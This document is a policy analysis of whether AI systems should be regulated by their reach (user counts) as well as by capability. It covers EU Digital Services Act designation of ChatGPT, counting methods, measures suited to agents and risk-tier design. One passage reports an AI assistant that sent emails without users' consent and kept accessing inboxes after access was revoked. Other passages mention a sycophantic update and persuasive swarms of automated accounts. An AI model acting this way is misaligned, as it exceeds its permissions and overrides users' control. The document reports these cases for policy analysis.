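### Does the designation cover ordinary conversations?

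Many ChatGPT conversations don't use web search. Someone who asks for help with a breakup or a speech may get an answer based only on what the model learned in training. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe the 159.1 million search users as only part of ChatGPT's EU audience.

They note that the designation doesn't seem to separate ChatGPT's functions and that the status of its chat function is still unsettled. The Commission has previously tied designations to one part of a service. It designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messages, and PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the Commission designated WhatsApp for its Channels feature.

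If a future version of ChatGPT encouraged people's delusions in long conversations, without searching the web, OpenAI might have to assess that danger under the Digital Services Act. The Act requires OpenAI to assess risks from its search service and any "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system. If that argument fails, they think the Commission could still examine how OpenAI trains the model, because training also affects the answers ChatGPT gives after a search. But that would be a less direct way to deal with a problem in private conversations.

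The text of the decision might clarify this, but the Commission had not published it by 6 November.

A chatbot can also come under the Act through the platform that hosts it. When the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommendation systems in January 2026, it didn't need a separate count of Grok's users because X, which has 115.1 million monthly EU users, was already on its list.

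An assistant that neither searched the web nor showed one user's content to the public would probably not qualify by either route, even with 200 million users, because the user count matters only after a service has met one of the Act's definitions.

### What OpenAI has to do

According to the Commission's press release, OpenAI has four months from notification, until January 2027, to comply with the additional duties. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gave the deadline as the end of November, and PPC Land gave it as the end of December.

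OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risk that its service spreads illegal content or harms elections, public security, fundamental rights, children, or users' physical and mental well-being. It must also assess these risks before introducing any function likely to have a critical effect on them. This second requirement is the closest the Act comes to a safety test before release, and it applies based on how a change could affect the public, whether or not the model has become more capable.

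Independent auditors will check OpenAI's compliance every year. The company will also have to publish a searchable record of the advertisements it shows in ChatGPT, which began carrying them in Europe in August 2026. That record would show who paid to reach ChatGPT's users, but it would not reveal a slant in the chatbot's answers.

Data access could help more with that problem. Approved researchers will be able to request information from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and other researchers will have a right to data that is already public on ChatGPT's interface. After the sycophantic update of 2025, only OpenAI had the records that might have shown how many people the update affected. Under the new rules, outside researchers could at least ask for such records, if the designation covers the chat function.

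These duties require OpenAI to look for harm, reduce it and let others check. None of them limits how many people may use ChatGPT or how persuasive it may be. Enforcement can be slow. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million two years later for failing to assess the risks from illegal products.

The Commission can also withdraw the status. In May 2025, it did so for the pornography site Stripchat, whose audience was below 45 million, and the extra duties ended four months later. A model can lose users in a way that it doesn't lose capabilities, so a tier based on users has to let models move down as well as up.

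### Counting revenue instead of users

Two American state laws use a different measure of size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its full set of duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers that have trained a model above the same computing threshold but had less revenue have lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents.

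New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

Revenue is a practical threshold because companies already calculate it and it gives some idea of whether they can afford to comply. But it measures the developer rather than the audience. A company that earned $2 billion from a few thousand corporate customers would be above the threshold, while one that gave a free assistant to 100 million people and earned $50 million from advertising would be below it. A developer that released its model for anyone to download might earn almost nothing from a very large audience.

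A user threshold would also be a poor match for the harms that California's law covers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as weapons or cyberattacks. Like OpenAI's criteria, this definition leaves out small changes in many people's opinions over months.

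The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, combines user counts with financial size. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if its turnover or market value is high enough and it runs a major service with at least 45 million monthly end-users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT's new status as a search engine makes a gatekeeper designation more likely. Designation would bring duties about fair competition, not persuasion or safety.

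This table compares what each rule counts and what happens when a developer crosses the line.

| Rule | What it counts | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | Manipulative capability, then the scale of release | No number | Safeguards and a safety case before wide release |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Capabilities in three areas, without persuasion | "High" or "Critical" level | Safeguards before release or during development |
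| AI Act, Article 51 | Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | Notification and the stricter duties |
| AI Act, Annex XIII | Registered business users in the EU | 10,000 | None unless the Commission designates the model |
| AI Act, Annex XIII | Registered end-users | No number | None unless the Commission designates the model |
| Digital Services Act | Average monthly users in the EU | 45 million | Designation, then risk assessments, audits and data access |
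| Digital Markets Act | Company size, end-users and business users | 45 million monthly end-users and 10,000 yearly business users, plus a financial test | Competition duties after designation |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute and revenue | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million a year | A published safety framework and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Revenue of large frontier developers | More than $500 million a year | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours |

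## How could reach be measured, and what would the count miss?

The counting method that Röttger and colleagues propose for the EU AI Act would work fairly well for chatbots, but it would miss most of the people an AI agent can affect. It counts only people who use the model directly, by giving it input and getting its answer. It leaves out people with only indirect exposure, such as someone who reads an AI-written article.

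### Counting a model's users

The method has four steps.

1. Every company that gives people access to a general-purpose model counts its users in the EU. This includes companies that host somebody else's model, as Amazon does with Anthropic's Claude.
2. Companies whose total number of users falls below a *reporting threshold* file nothing.
3. Each month, the other companies file up to three figures for each model. These are the registered users of their apps and websites, the IP addresses of visitors who don't register, and the customers of their API, the connection through which other software uses the model. Each figure includes only those who sent more than *N* requests to that model in a period *T*.
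4. The regulator adds up all the figures for each model and compares the total with a *trigger*. Above the trigger, the model's reach counts as a factor in deciding whether it poses a systemic risk.

Röttger and colleagues suggest a month for *T*. They want *N* to be above 1, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. For APIs, they count customers rather than requests or access keys, because one customer can send many requests and hold many keys.

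A few large companies are expected to serve most users, and many small ones to serve the rest. A reporting threshold in the thousands of users would therefore include hundreds of companies, and the regulator could adjust it to cover, for example, 90% of users. The trigger would be in the millions because it should apply only to the most widely used models.

Nobody has the data to check these expectations. Röttger and colleagues suggest that companies start reporting several months before the regulator sets the thresholds. They leave open whether the AI Act allows the regulator to require these reports.

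### Why public figures won't do

Röttger and colleagues reject public figures, such as downloads or Google searches for a model's name, because they can't show how many people in the EU use a particular model in a particular month. These figures would be easier to use, but a news story can lead thousands of people to search for a model without any of them trying it. Closed models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, also have no download counts.

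Even for open models, downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report* that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing these models, counts every request for a model's files as a download. A company might download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while an automated test might download a small model every night.

Lambert and Brand still find downloads useful for following broad trends, because they correlate strongly with the other usage data available. But the rankings can differ, as when Alibaba's Qwen models had by far the most downloads while DeepSeek's models led on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between a model's downloads and its "likes" on Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025)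 describes Hugging Face's internal data, which has duplicates removed, as more precise than the public counts, but this data still measures downloads rather than people.

Surveys do count people, but most people can name only the product they use, such as ChatGPT, and not the specific model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The regulator would also need a large sample from across the EU every month, which would be expensive. Röttger and colleagues accept that a survey could give reasonable estimates for products and families of models. Their main objection would therefore matter much less if the law put products rather than models into risk tiers, as the Digital Services Act does with online services.

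### A worked example

Suppose a company makes a model and offers it in its own app. Two cloud services sell API access to the model, and a homework app runs on the first. In this invented example, the companies file the following figures for one month.

| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's app | Registered users | 2,000,000 |
| Maker's app | IP addresses of unregistered visitors | 400,000 |
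| First cloud service | API customers | 6,000 |
| Second cloud service | API customers | 4,000 |
| Homework app | Registered users | 1,500,000 |
| **Total** | | **3,910,000** |

This total counts some people more than once. The 400,000 IP addresses belong to 250,000 people, because many people use the app both at home and on a mobile network. Of those 250,000, 100,000 also used the app while signed in, so the IP addresses add 150,000 new people. Another 500,000 people use both the maker's app and the homework app. The company behind the homework app is also a customer of the first cloud service, which adds one more duplicate. Without the duplicates, the total is about 3,160,000.

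The filed total also leaves some people out. The second cloud service's customers include 500 small firms, each with an app that has 800 users. If the reporting threshold is 5,000 users, none of these firms has to file, so their 400,000 users appear only as 500 API customers. If none of these users uses the other apps, about 3,560,000 people use the model. The filed total is about 10% too high, and a trigger of 3.7 million would wrongly apply to the model.

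Röttger and colleagues call the likely effect of double counting "negligible". They are right about the homework company, which adds one to a total of millions, but they give no figures for how many people use the same model through several apps. Companies may not know how much double counting there is. For example, the shopping site AliExpress reported 135.9 million monthly EU users under the Digital Services Act in *Average Monthly Active Recipients* (2023), but said that this included visitors it couldn't track, some of whom it might have counted twice.

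Companies could find out how many users they share by matching email addresses, but somebody would then hold a list of which AI products each person uses. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) explains that the Digital Services Act neither requires nor permits companies to track people to avoid counting them twice.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act takes a less intrusive approach. It requires companies to report signed-in users separately from counts based on IP addresses or cookies, and to explain any risk of overcounting or undercounting. A regulator could also estimate the overlap with an occasional survey, since people know which apps they use. These refinements wouldn't matter much for a model with 50 million users, because the total would be far above the trigger.

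### Models that are hard to count

Röttger and colleagues leave out people who run a model only for themselves, which is possible with open-weight models because anyone can download their files. They don't expect these people to number in the millions, and some evidence supports this. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that researchers scanning the internet found 175,108 computers in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models privately. More than a third of these appeared in the scans only once. Even if ten people used each computer, that would be 1.75 million people worldwide, divided among several models.

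The scan found only computers that were reachable from the public internet, so the total could be much higher. A regulator would also struggle to get reports from the computers' owners, since the researchers couldn't identify the type of network for nearly a fifth of them. Leaving these computers out of the count probably still matters little for ordinary private use. It matters more for influence campaigns, because one person with a private model can run thousands of accounts.

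Reach is also hard to count for each model when a product uses several. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) describes a setting that sends each request to one of several models from different makers, depending on how complex the request is and which models are available. ChatGPT's "Auto" setting switches between a faster model and one that reasons for longer. According to a September release note from OpenAI (2026), ChatGPT's voice mode can hand harder questions to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, so a single spoken conversation can involve several models.

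Suppose someone sends twelve requests a month and the product splits them evenly among four models, so each model answers three. If *N* is the minimum number of monthly requests that makes someone a model's user, she counts as a user of all four when *N* is 2 but of none when *N* is 5, although she would have counted if one model had answered everything. A company close to the trigger could avoid it by spreading its users' requests over several nearly identical versions of a model. To prevent that, the regulator could count related versions together and ask for the number of people using the whole product. Companies probably have the records, since GitHub already shows users which model wrote each answer.

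Some resellers also give the wrong model name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 access points run by unofficial resellers and found that 11 failed a check of which model was answering. If those resellers filed reports, they could credit a popular model with users who never received an answer from it.

A regulator could test for this from outside. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, identify a model by asking it for random numbers or strings, because each model has its own habits when it tries to be random. The test can also estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute:

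Share replaced = (*f* − *a*) ÷ (*q* − *a*)

Here *f* is the share of the reseller's answers that are suspicious, *a* is the share that would be suspicious from the real model, and *q* is the share that would be suspicious from the substitute. If those shares are 20%, 5% and 55%, the reseller is sending 30% of requests to the substitute. In tests with commercial models that were different enough to tell apart, the method detected substitution at that level 85% of the time.

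Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that someone can train a weaker model to fool this kind of test. Their test flagged a difference in 14 of 15 pairs of companies that offered the same model, because the companies ran it with different compression or software. The regulator would have to decide how different two copies can be before they count as separate models.

### People who never chose to use the model

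Röttger and colleagues exclude indirect exposure because almost every internet user has seen a major model's output, perhaps in a social media feed or an advertisement. If these users all counted, every major model would have the same enormous reach, and the number would be useless for sorting models into tiers.

Counting only direct users would miss most of a persuasive agent's audience. An operator whose 5,000 accounts reached 1.5 million people would appear in its cloud service's report as one API customer. If the operator ran an open-weight model on its own computers, nobody would report anything.

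Agents can also reach strangers by email. In September 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier published *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, which included two messages from senders who described themselves as autonomous AI agents. Schneier had not asked to hear from them, and it isn't certain that they were AI agents. If he had replied and an agent had answered, he would have been a direct user by Röttger and colleagues' definition, because he would have given a model input and received its answer. But the company providing the model would still see only the agent's owner as a customer.

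The argument that indirect exposure is "effectively infinite" is a good objection to counting everyone who has ever seen anything made with AI, but a weaker one to counting the people who saw a particular agent's posts in a particular month. European law already requires counts of this kind. According to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers*, anyone exposed to content on an online platform is an active user, even if they only scroll past it. A search engine has to count only people who enter a query and see results. X's user count therefore includes people who merely read Grok's public replies, while OpenAI's count for ChatGPT search includes only people who ask it something.

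Grok's public replies also show that indirect exposure can be limited. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of more than 1.5 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI service, on X between February and September 2025. It also cites a study of 169,137 exchanges with Grok, which found that the answers often had small audiences. In *Asking Grok* (2026), researchers identified 69,157 posts that people had asked Grok about, so outsiders can trace some of this activity.

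Tracing becomes much harder once a person copies the text. If someone uses ChatGPT to write an article and a newspaper publishes it, OpenAI doesn't know how many people read it, and the newspaper may not know that AI wrote it. A workable rule might count the people who see what an AI system posts or sends by itself, and leave out AI-written text that people publish themselves. That rule would include most AI swarms but miss planted articles, which have been among the more successful tactics of covert campaigns.

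### Measures that suit agents

Four measures could fill some of the gaps. Access for outside researchers would help to check them.

| Measure | Who holds the data | How someone could game it | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of an agent's posts | Social media platforms | Post through human accounts, or use bots to inflate a rival's views | Records of what each person saw |
| Time spent with a system | The company running the product | Split conversations between products, or leave them open | Records of when and how long people talk |
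| Accounts under one operator | Platforms and model companies, each with part of the picture | Use front companies, borrowed accounts or private models | Identity checks that weaken anonymity |
| Permission to contact strangers | Agent developers and messaging services | Call strangers "contacts", or have a person press "send" | Records of who contacted whom |
| Data access for researchers | Platforms and search engines | Release only totals, or delay requests | Outsiders may see personal data |

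Views are the most direct measure of indirect exposure. The Digital Markets Act sets a precedent by counting each person shown at least one advertisement in a month as a user of the advertising service. A similar count for AI agents would require platforms to know which accounts are agents. One of Schneier's correspondents complained that there is no channel for labeling bots voluntarily. Creating one would make disclosed agents easier to count, but covert operators wouldn't use it.

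Total views could still mislead, because a small group may account for most of the exposures, as in Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign. A platform should therefore report how many people saw an agent's posts once, ten times or a hundred times. It could do this without giving the regulator anyone's name.

**Time spent** would separate casual users from people who rely heavily on a system. Ten million people who each use a chatbot for one minute spend the same total time as 100,000 people who each use it for 100 minutes, but the smaller group probably faces more risk of gradual influence. So a regulator would need to see how the time is distributed. OpenAI already has such data, because it limits some customers to three hours a day with one of its voice models. This measure doesn't work well for posts and emails, which people may read in seconds without the sender knowing.

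**The number of accounts under one operator** comes closest to measuring coordination capacity, although it doesn't show whether the accounts can get anyone to act. Existing rules for counting users don't help much. The Digital Markets Act counts each business account as a separate user, so it could treat one operator with 5,000 accounts as 5,000 businesses. The Digital Services Act lets platforms leave bots they can identify out of the count.

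Platforms would need to compare login records, phone numbers and payments to group accounts correctly. A model company might see that one customer was writing in thousands of voices, but not where the text ended up. Combining the two kinds of data would improve the count but reduce privacy further, particularly for dissidents who post anonymously. The rule would also need to allow for legitimate operators, such as a newspaper with separate accounts for sport, weather and each city it covers.

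A regulator could check an agent's **permission to contact strangers** before release, whereas views and time spent accumulate only afterwards. If 50,000 people each have an agent that may write to 20 strangers a day, the agents could contact up to a million people daily. A count of direct users would show only 50,000. A developer could reduce this potential reach by lowering the limit or asking the owner to approve each message.

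However, an agent may do things that nobody permitted. The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes an assistant that sent emails without its users' consent and kept accessing their inboxes after they had revoked its access. A regulator should therefore compare agents' permissions with the number of strangers the agents contact. Email services could supply that number without revealing the messages' content.

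### Letting researchers check the figures

All of these measures depend on companies reporting honestly, and outsiders have lost some of their best ways to check. X withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

The Digital Services Act gives "vetted researchers" another route to data from very large platforms and search engines. Under guidance from the European Commission (2025), they must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or ways to reduce them, and publish their results for free. These conditions are reasonable, but the process has been slow. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), a team recounts applying for TikTok data on the day the application portal opened in October 2025. Nearly four months later,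 the team learned that it had failed five of the seven criteria. Among other things, it had not proved that it was independent of commercial interests or shown that it could keep the data secure.

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that national regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. At that speed, researchers could audit a company's past figures but couldn't help produce a monthly count.

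Researchers whose applications for platform data succeed may still not get what they need. Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that the Digital Services Act never defines "data", and argues that platforms use this gap to offer only aggregated, predefined datasets. Such a dataset might show that an agent's posts got a million views, but not whether a million people each saw one post or a thousand people each saw a thousand posts.

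## Should reach set risk tiers alongside capability?

Even with a perfect count of users, a regulator would have to decide how to use it. The count could move a system into a stricter tier by itself, be combined with capability in a single score, adjust the safeguards within a tier, or trigger separate duties. Separate duties work best on four invented test systems, mainly because they can be fitted to the harm. None of the four rules catches a swarm of small accounts if it counts only users.

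### Four rules and four systems

| Rule | How it works | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Either one | High capability or high reach puts a system in the stricter tier | Recital 111 of the EU AI Act |
| Score | Capability multiplied by reach decides the tier | Public health scores that multiply reach by effectiveness |
| Capability first | Capability decides the tier, and reach adjusts the safeguards | Google's Frontier Safety Framework |
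| Separate regime | Capability and reach each have their own thresholds and duties | The Digital Services Act, alongside company frameworks |

To compare the rules, suppose testers rate every system's dangerous capabilities, including persuasion, from 0 to 10. The capability threshold is 7, the reach threshold is 10 million direct users, and the score threshold is their product, 70 million.

| System | Capability | Direct users | Score |
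|---|---|---|---|
| Popular assistant | 4 | 150 million | 600 million |
| Frontier model in testing | 9 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Swarm of 5,000 accounts with 300 followers each | 4 | 1 (the operator) | 4 |
| Persuasive system aimed at one senior official | 8 | 1 (the official) | 8 |

The rules then give these results.

| System | Either one | Score | Capability first | Separate regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
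| Popular assistant | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Frontier model in testing | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Swarm | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless it counts accounts |
| System aimed at an official | Caught | Missed | Caught, perhaps with weaker safeguards | Caught |

### Why the rules miss some systems

A score that multiplies capability by reach does worst, because it rates a frontier model with only 200 users as harmless. Multiplying the two suits a slanted assistant, which does more harm as more people use it, but fails for harms that need only one user, such as an attack with a pathogen made from the model's instructions.

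With the threshold set this way, the score also can't catch any system that the either-one rule misses, because a system below both thresholds always scores below their product. Taking the logarithm of the audience, so that each tenfold increase adds one point, would stop huge audiences from dominating the score. The assistant would then score 33 and the frontier model 21, but the equivalent threshold would be 49, so the score would catch neither. The system aimed at the official would score zero however persuasive it was, because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

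A capability-first rule misses the assistant because the assistant's model is unremarkable. A broader version could require extra safeguards for popular systems in the lower tier too, which would make it much like a separate regime. The rule could also fail in the official's case, because a reviewer who sees an audience of one might relax the safeguards even though the choice of that person makes the system dangerous.

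The either-one rule and the separate regime cover the same systems but impose different duties. Under the either-one rule, the assistant's developer would have the same duties as the developer of a frontier model, including strong protection against theft of the model's files, which would do nothing about a political slant. The waste may be modest, though, because Röttger and colleagues found that most of the duties for the stricter class in a draft of the EU's Code of Practice were general enough to cover bias as well. The main exceptions were red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and protecting the model's files.

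The swarm escapes both the reach and capability tiers because its operator is one customer using a mediocre model. Counting viewers instead of customers wouldn't catch it, since its 1.5 million viewers are still far below the 10 million threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to catch it would also bring in many ordinary services. A better test would count the automated accounts under one operator, with a threshold of perhaps 1,000.

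Testers will catch the system aimed at the official only if they test the finished product for persuasion. OpenAI's framework no longer tracks persuasion. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, further training made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger one. Testers who rated only the original model might give it a 4.

A reach threshold can also cover services that hardly influence anyone's opinions, such as a popular translation app. Limiting the threshold to certain kinds of service would avoid this.

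### Rules that tighten as use grows

China has done this for AI companions. Chen (2026) reports in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* that five government departments issued rules for "anthropomorphic" AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. According to the law firm Han Kun (2026), the rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual partners. They do not cover ordinary customer service bots, question-answering tools or work assistants.

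A provider must assess safety and send the authorities a report when it launches such a service, when new technology significantly changes the service, or when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Possible risks to national security or the public interest also trigger an assessment. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, also describes one assessment before launch and another at the user thresholds.

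Any one of the triggers is enough, but the rule applies only to a kind of service that could plausibly influence its users. It also applies at a much smaller share of the population than the EU's rule for very large platforms. The trigger of 100,000 people is about 0.007% of China's population, while the EU's threshold is about 10% of its population.

A separate set of Chinese ethics rules comes closer to using capability as the trigger for review. According to Han Kun, the rules require expert review of algorithms able to guide "social consciousness", roughly what the public thinks. Companies can skip this review if they have already registered the algorithm, with an ethics review, under other rules.

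China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, comes closer to combining capability and reach. It grades AI risks by the system's level of intelligence, what people use it for and the scale of use. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the five grades, which run from "low" to "extremely serious". The framework isn't binding. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call the grading system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", but note that the standards committee behind it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard ten days after the framework was published.

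European researchers Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend the most expensive safety evaluations only for models that either pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. The second condition concerns where people will use a model, not how many will use it, so a popular assistant for everyday questions might meet neither condition.

### Safeguards for a large audience

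Röttger and colleagues point out that harms from reach come from ordinary use and need to be detected and prevented differently from harms caused by dangerous capabilities. Four safeguards seem especially suitable.

In a staged rollout, a company releases an update to a small group first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. If an update seriously harms one user in 100,000, a first stage with 300,000 users would have a 95% chance of including at least one case and harm about three people on average.

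But the company would have to notice that the update had caused those three cases. If 10 in every 100,000 users would have had a mental health crisis that month anyway, the first stage would include about 33 crises instead of 30, a difference that could easily be random variation. The company would need about 8 million people on the new version and 8 million on the old one to have a 50% chance of a statistically significant result, and by then the update would have harmed about 80 people. Staged rollouts work much better for faults that are common or easy to recognise, such as constant flattery.

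A bias audit checks a system's answers for slant, so it can be done before anyone uses the system. Auditors might ask for the best arguments for and against the same tax and compare the quality of the answers. They should repeat this with prompts that seem to come from conservative and liberal users, because some assistants adapt to the person. With 10,000 independent comparisons, an auditor could just about distinguish a 51–49 lean from an even split, though no individual user could notice a slant that small. But the audit wouldn't show whether the slant changed anyone's mind.

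Account limits target swarms of automated accounts. If each verified operator could run at most 50, someone who wanted 5,000 would need 100 false or borrowed identities. That would make a swarm more expensive to run and its operator more likely to get caught, but the limit would work only on platforms that could tell which accounts were automated.

Giving researchers access to conversations could help detect the slow effects that are hardest to see. With users' consent, researchers could compare these conversations with surveys over several months to learn whether people's opinions moved toward an assistant's slant. This would come too late to prevent the first harm, but it would provide evidence that tests before release cannot.

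A regulator could require specific safeguards for each tier or let companies choose any combination that reduces risk enough. Caputo and colleagues describe both approaches. Letting companies choose gives them an incentive to find cheaper safeguards, but the regulator then needs to know how much each safeguard reduces the risk. Nobody knows this for political slant, so requiring specific safeguards is more practical for now.

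### Is the harm too small to matter?

Röttger and colleagues, who support counting users, concede that harms from reach are probably less severe than those from dangerous capabilities. Others think people have exaggerated the danger. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay argue that generative AI influenced the 2024 elections much less than many people predicted, and that traditional influences such as politicians' willingness to lie mattered far more.

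Simon and Altay's main reason is that mass persuasion is difficult with any technology. They cite a review of 40 field experiments which found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters were each shown an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effects. AI can produce false stories cheaply, but the internet already has more of them than people want to read. A new story must get somebody's attention before it can have any effect, and Simon and Altay call this the main bottleneck.

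Reason's *AI Isn't Destabilizing Elections* reports that Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan analysed 78 examples of AI-generated political content and found that much of it wasn't deceptive.

Simon returned to the subject in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, after a large study by the UK's AI Security Institute showed that chatbots can be persuasive. He still expects them to have little effect on election results, partly because people in the study were paid to talk to the models. He worries more that governments, politicians and news organisations will erode trust in themselves by using AI carelessly.

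These are good reasons not to treat every AI-written post as a threat to democracy, but weaker reasons to ignore reach. If attention is the main limit on persuasion, the systems that already have people's attention deserve the most scrutiny, and a capability test can't identify them. The field experiments also studied campaigns trying to win over voters, who may be less guarded when an assistant answers a question they asked.

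Simon and Altay do consider that case. They say a chatbot's mistake is not fundamentally different from one made by a friend or colleague, which people cope with all the time. But friends often err in different directions, while an assistant can give millions of people the same mistake. Simon and Altay also can't rule out that an AI company might deliberately slant its own system. They expect people to notice all but the subtlest attempts, but a bias audit would look for the subtle ones.

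Another reply is that mild harms may not stay mild. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that AI could cause several harms at once, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment, and that these could worsen one another until together they caused a catastrophe. For example, a cyberattack that shut down hospitals could do more harm if much of the public no longer believed official instructions.

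Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong, and he accepts that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on elections so far. His argument shows that harm from reach could become severe, but gives little reason to think it probably will. For now, a better case for a reach tier is that a small harm to very many people can still be worth preventing if the safeguards impose little burden.

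Regulators would still need some way to grade such harm without reliable numbers. Caputo and colleagues say that damage to the information environment seems "inherently qualitative" and suggest basing tiers on harmful scenarios. A system would be in a middle tier if part of a scenario came true and in the highest if all of it did. A popular assistant might be in the lowest tier if auditors had found a slant, the middle tier if users' opinions had moved with it, and the highest if the slant had probably changed the result of an election.

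### Attention and expertise

Röttger and colleagues list three concerns about adding reach to the AI Act. The change could burden more companies and dilute the Act's focus on what some see as the most critical risks. It could make the law more contentious in places where people regard bias as a political rather than technical matter. It would also require the regulator to understand social effects in addition to weapons and cyberattacks, which could strain its staff. They leave it to policymakers to weigh these concerns.

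The burden on companies is the easiest to limit. If a few models have many millions of users and most have very few, as Röttger and colleagues expect, a high threshold would affect only a handful of companies. Most of those probably already have a model in the stricter class because of its capabilities.

The shortage of expertise is more serious, because people who can test whether a model helps make a pathogen can rarely also measure political slant. A separate regime could give the two jobs to different teams, as the EU already partly does by regulating platforms under another law. But the teams would have to share information, or a company might have to explain the same update twice.

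Simon and Altay worry about a different kind of dilution, in which a disproportionate focus on AI distracts from older threats to democracy, such as keeping people from voting, intimidating election officials and attacking journalists. A law on popular assistants wouldn't stop a government from protecting its polling staff, but politicians have limited time and may prefer the newer problem. This seems a good reason to keep a reach tier simple, but not much of a reason to reject it.

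### Setting a tier before release

A developer can measure training compute and test capability before release, but nobody can count the users of a system that isn't out yet.

Reach is easiest to predict before release for the companies with the most users. When OpenAI changes the default model in ChatGPT, it knows roughly how many people will use the new one within days. The AI Act also leaves room for forecasts. Under its recital 111, as reproduced by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, thresholds for systemic risk could take account of "the number of users it may affect", which needn't mean the number it has already affected.

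Forecasts for a new company's first product would be much less reliable. A regulator could instead let the company release the product to a limited number of people, say 1 million, and require an assessment before more people can use it. China's rules for AI companions similarly require assessments when a service launches and when it reaches a certain size, but the triggers themselves don't require the service to stop growing while it prepares its report.

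Capability can also change after release, since new tools and techniques can make a model more dangerous. Caputo and colleagues therefore want companies to assign a preliminary tier before training and reconsider it at several points, including after release if the threats have changed. A change in reach could be another reason to reconsider the tier.

The assessment has to begin before the system reaches the threshold. ChatGPT search almost tripled its EU users in six months of 2025, so it was doubling about every four months. If an assessment takes four months and has to be ready when a service growing that fast reaches 45 million users, the assessment should start at about 22 million. Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers for errors in measuring risk, and a buffer for growth would follow the same logic.

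Tiers also need a sensible rule for when a model moves to a lower one. Röttger and colleagues propose that the regulator reassess reach about once a month, but a model with around 10 million users could then move in and out of the stricter tier all year. Setting a lower exit threshold, such as staying below 8 million users for three months in a row, would prevent that.

### A property of products, not models

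A model has the same abilities in a laboratory as in a popular app, but its audience depends on who offers it and how. This is a good argument against moving a model to a stricter tier when one company's product built on it succeeds. If a hospital uses the same model to summarise records, that product's success doesn't make the hospital's use any more dangerous.

The answer depends on where the fault is. When someone changed Grok's instructions in May 2025, the fault was in one product, and the same model would have behaved normally elsewhere. A slant from training would affect every product built on the model. Suppose 500 apps with 300,000 users each use one slanted model. No app would come near a threshold of 10 million users, but together they would expose 150 million people to the slant if their audiences didn't overlap.

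A regulator would therefore need both counts. The company behind a popular product could be responsible for its instructions, staged rollouts and effects on users, and the model's developer for auditing the model once its total audience was large. Röttger and colleagues already link a model's reach to the combined reach of the systems that use it, so the developer's count would come from the same reports.

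Tiers that ignored deployment would also be poor measures of danger. Caputo and colleagues say that risk assessments should consider both what a system can do and how people could use it in practice, including how capable the malicious actors are. Audience size would be another fact about use to consider.

### When a small audience is the dangerous one

In New Hampshire in 2024, up to 20,000 voters received automated calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Calvet-Bademunt, who writes for a free-speech organisation, describes this incident among several others. The number of people called would fall far below any user threshold discussed here, and the person who made the recording may have been the only direct user. In a close local election, 20,000 voters could still be more than enough to change the result.

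The system aimed at one senior official is a more extreme case. A regulator that gave influential people more weight in the count would have to make absurd official judgments, such as that a finance minister counts as much as 10 million voters. Officials would also have to disclose which AI systems they use.

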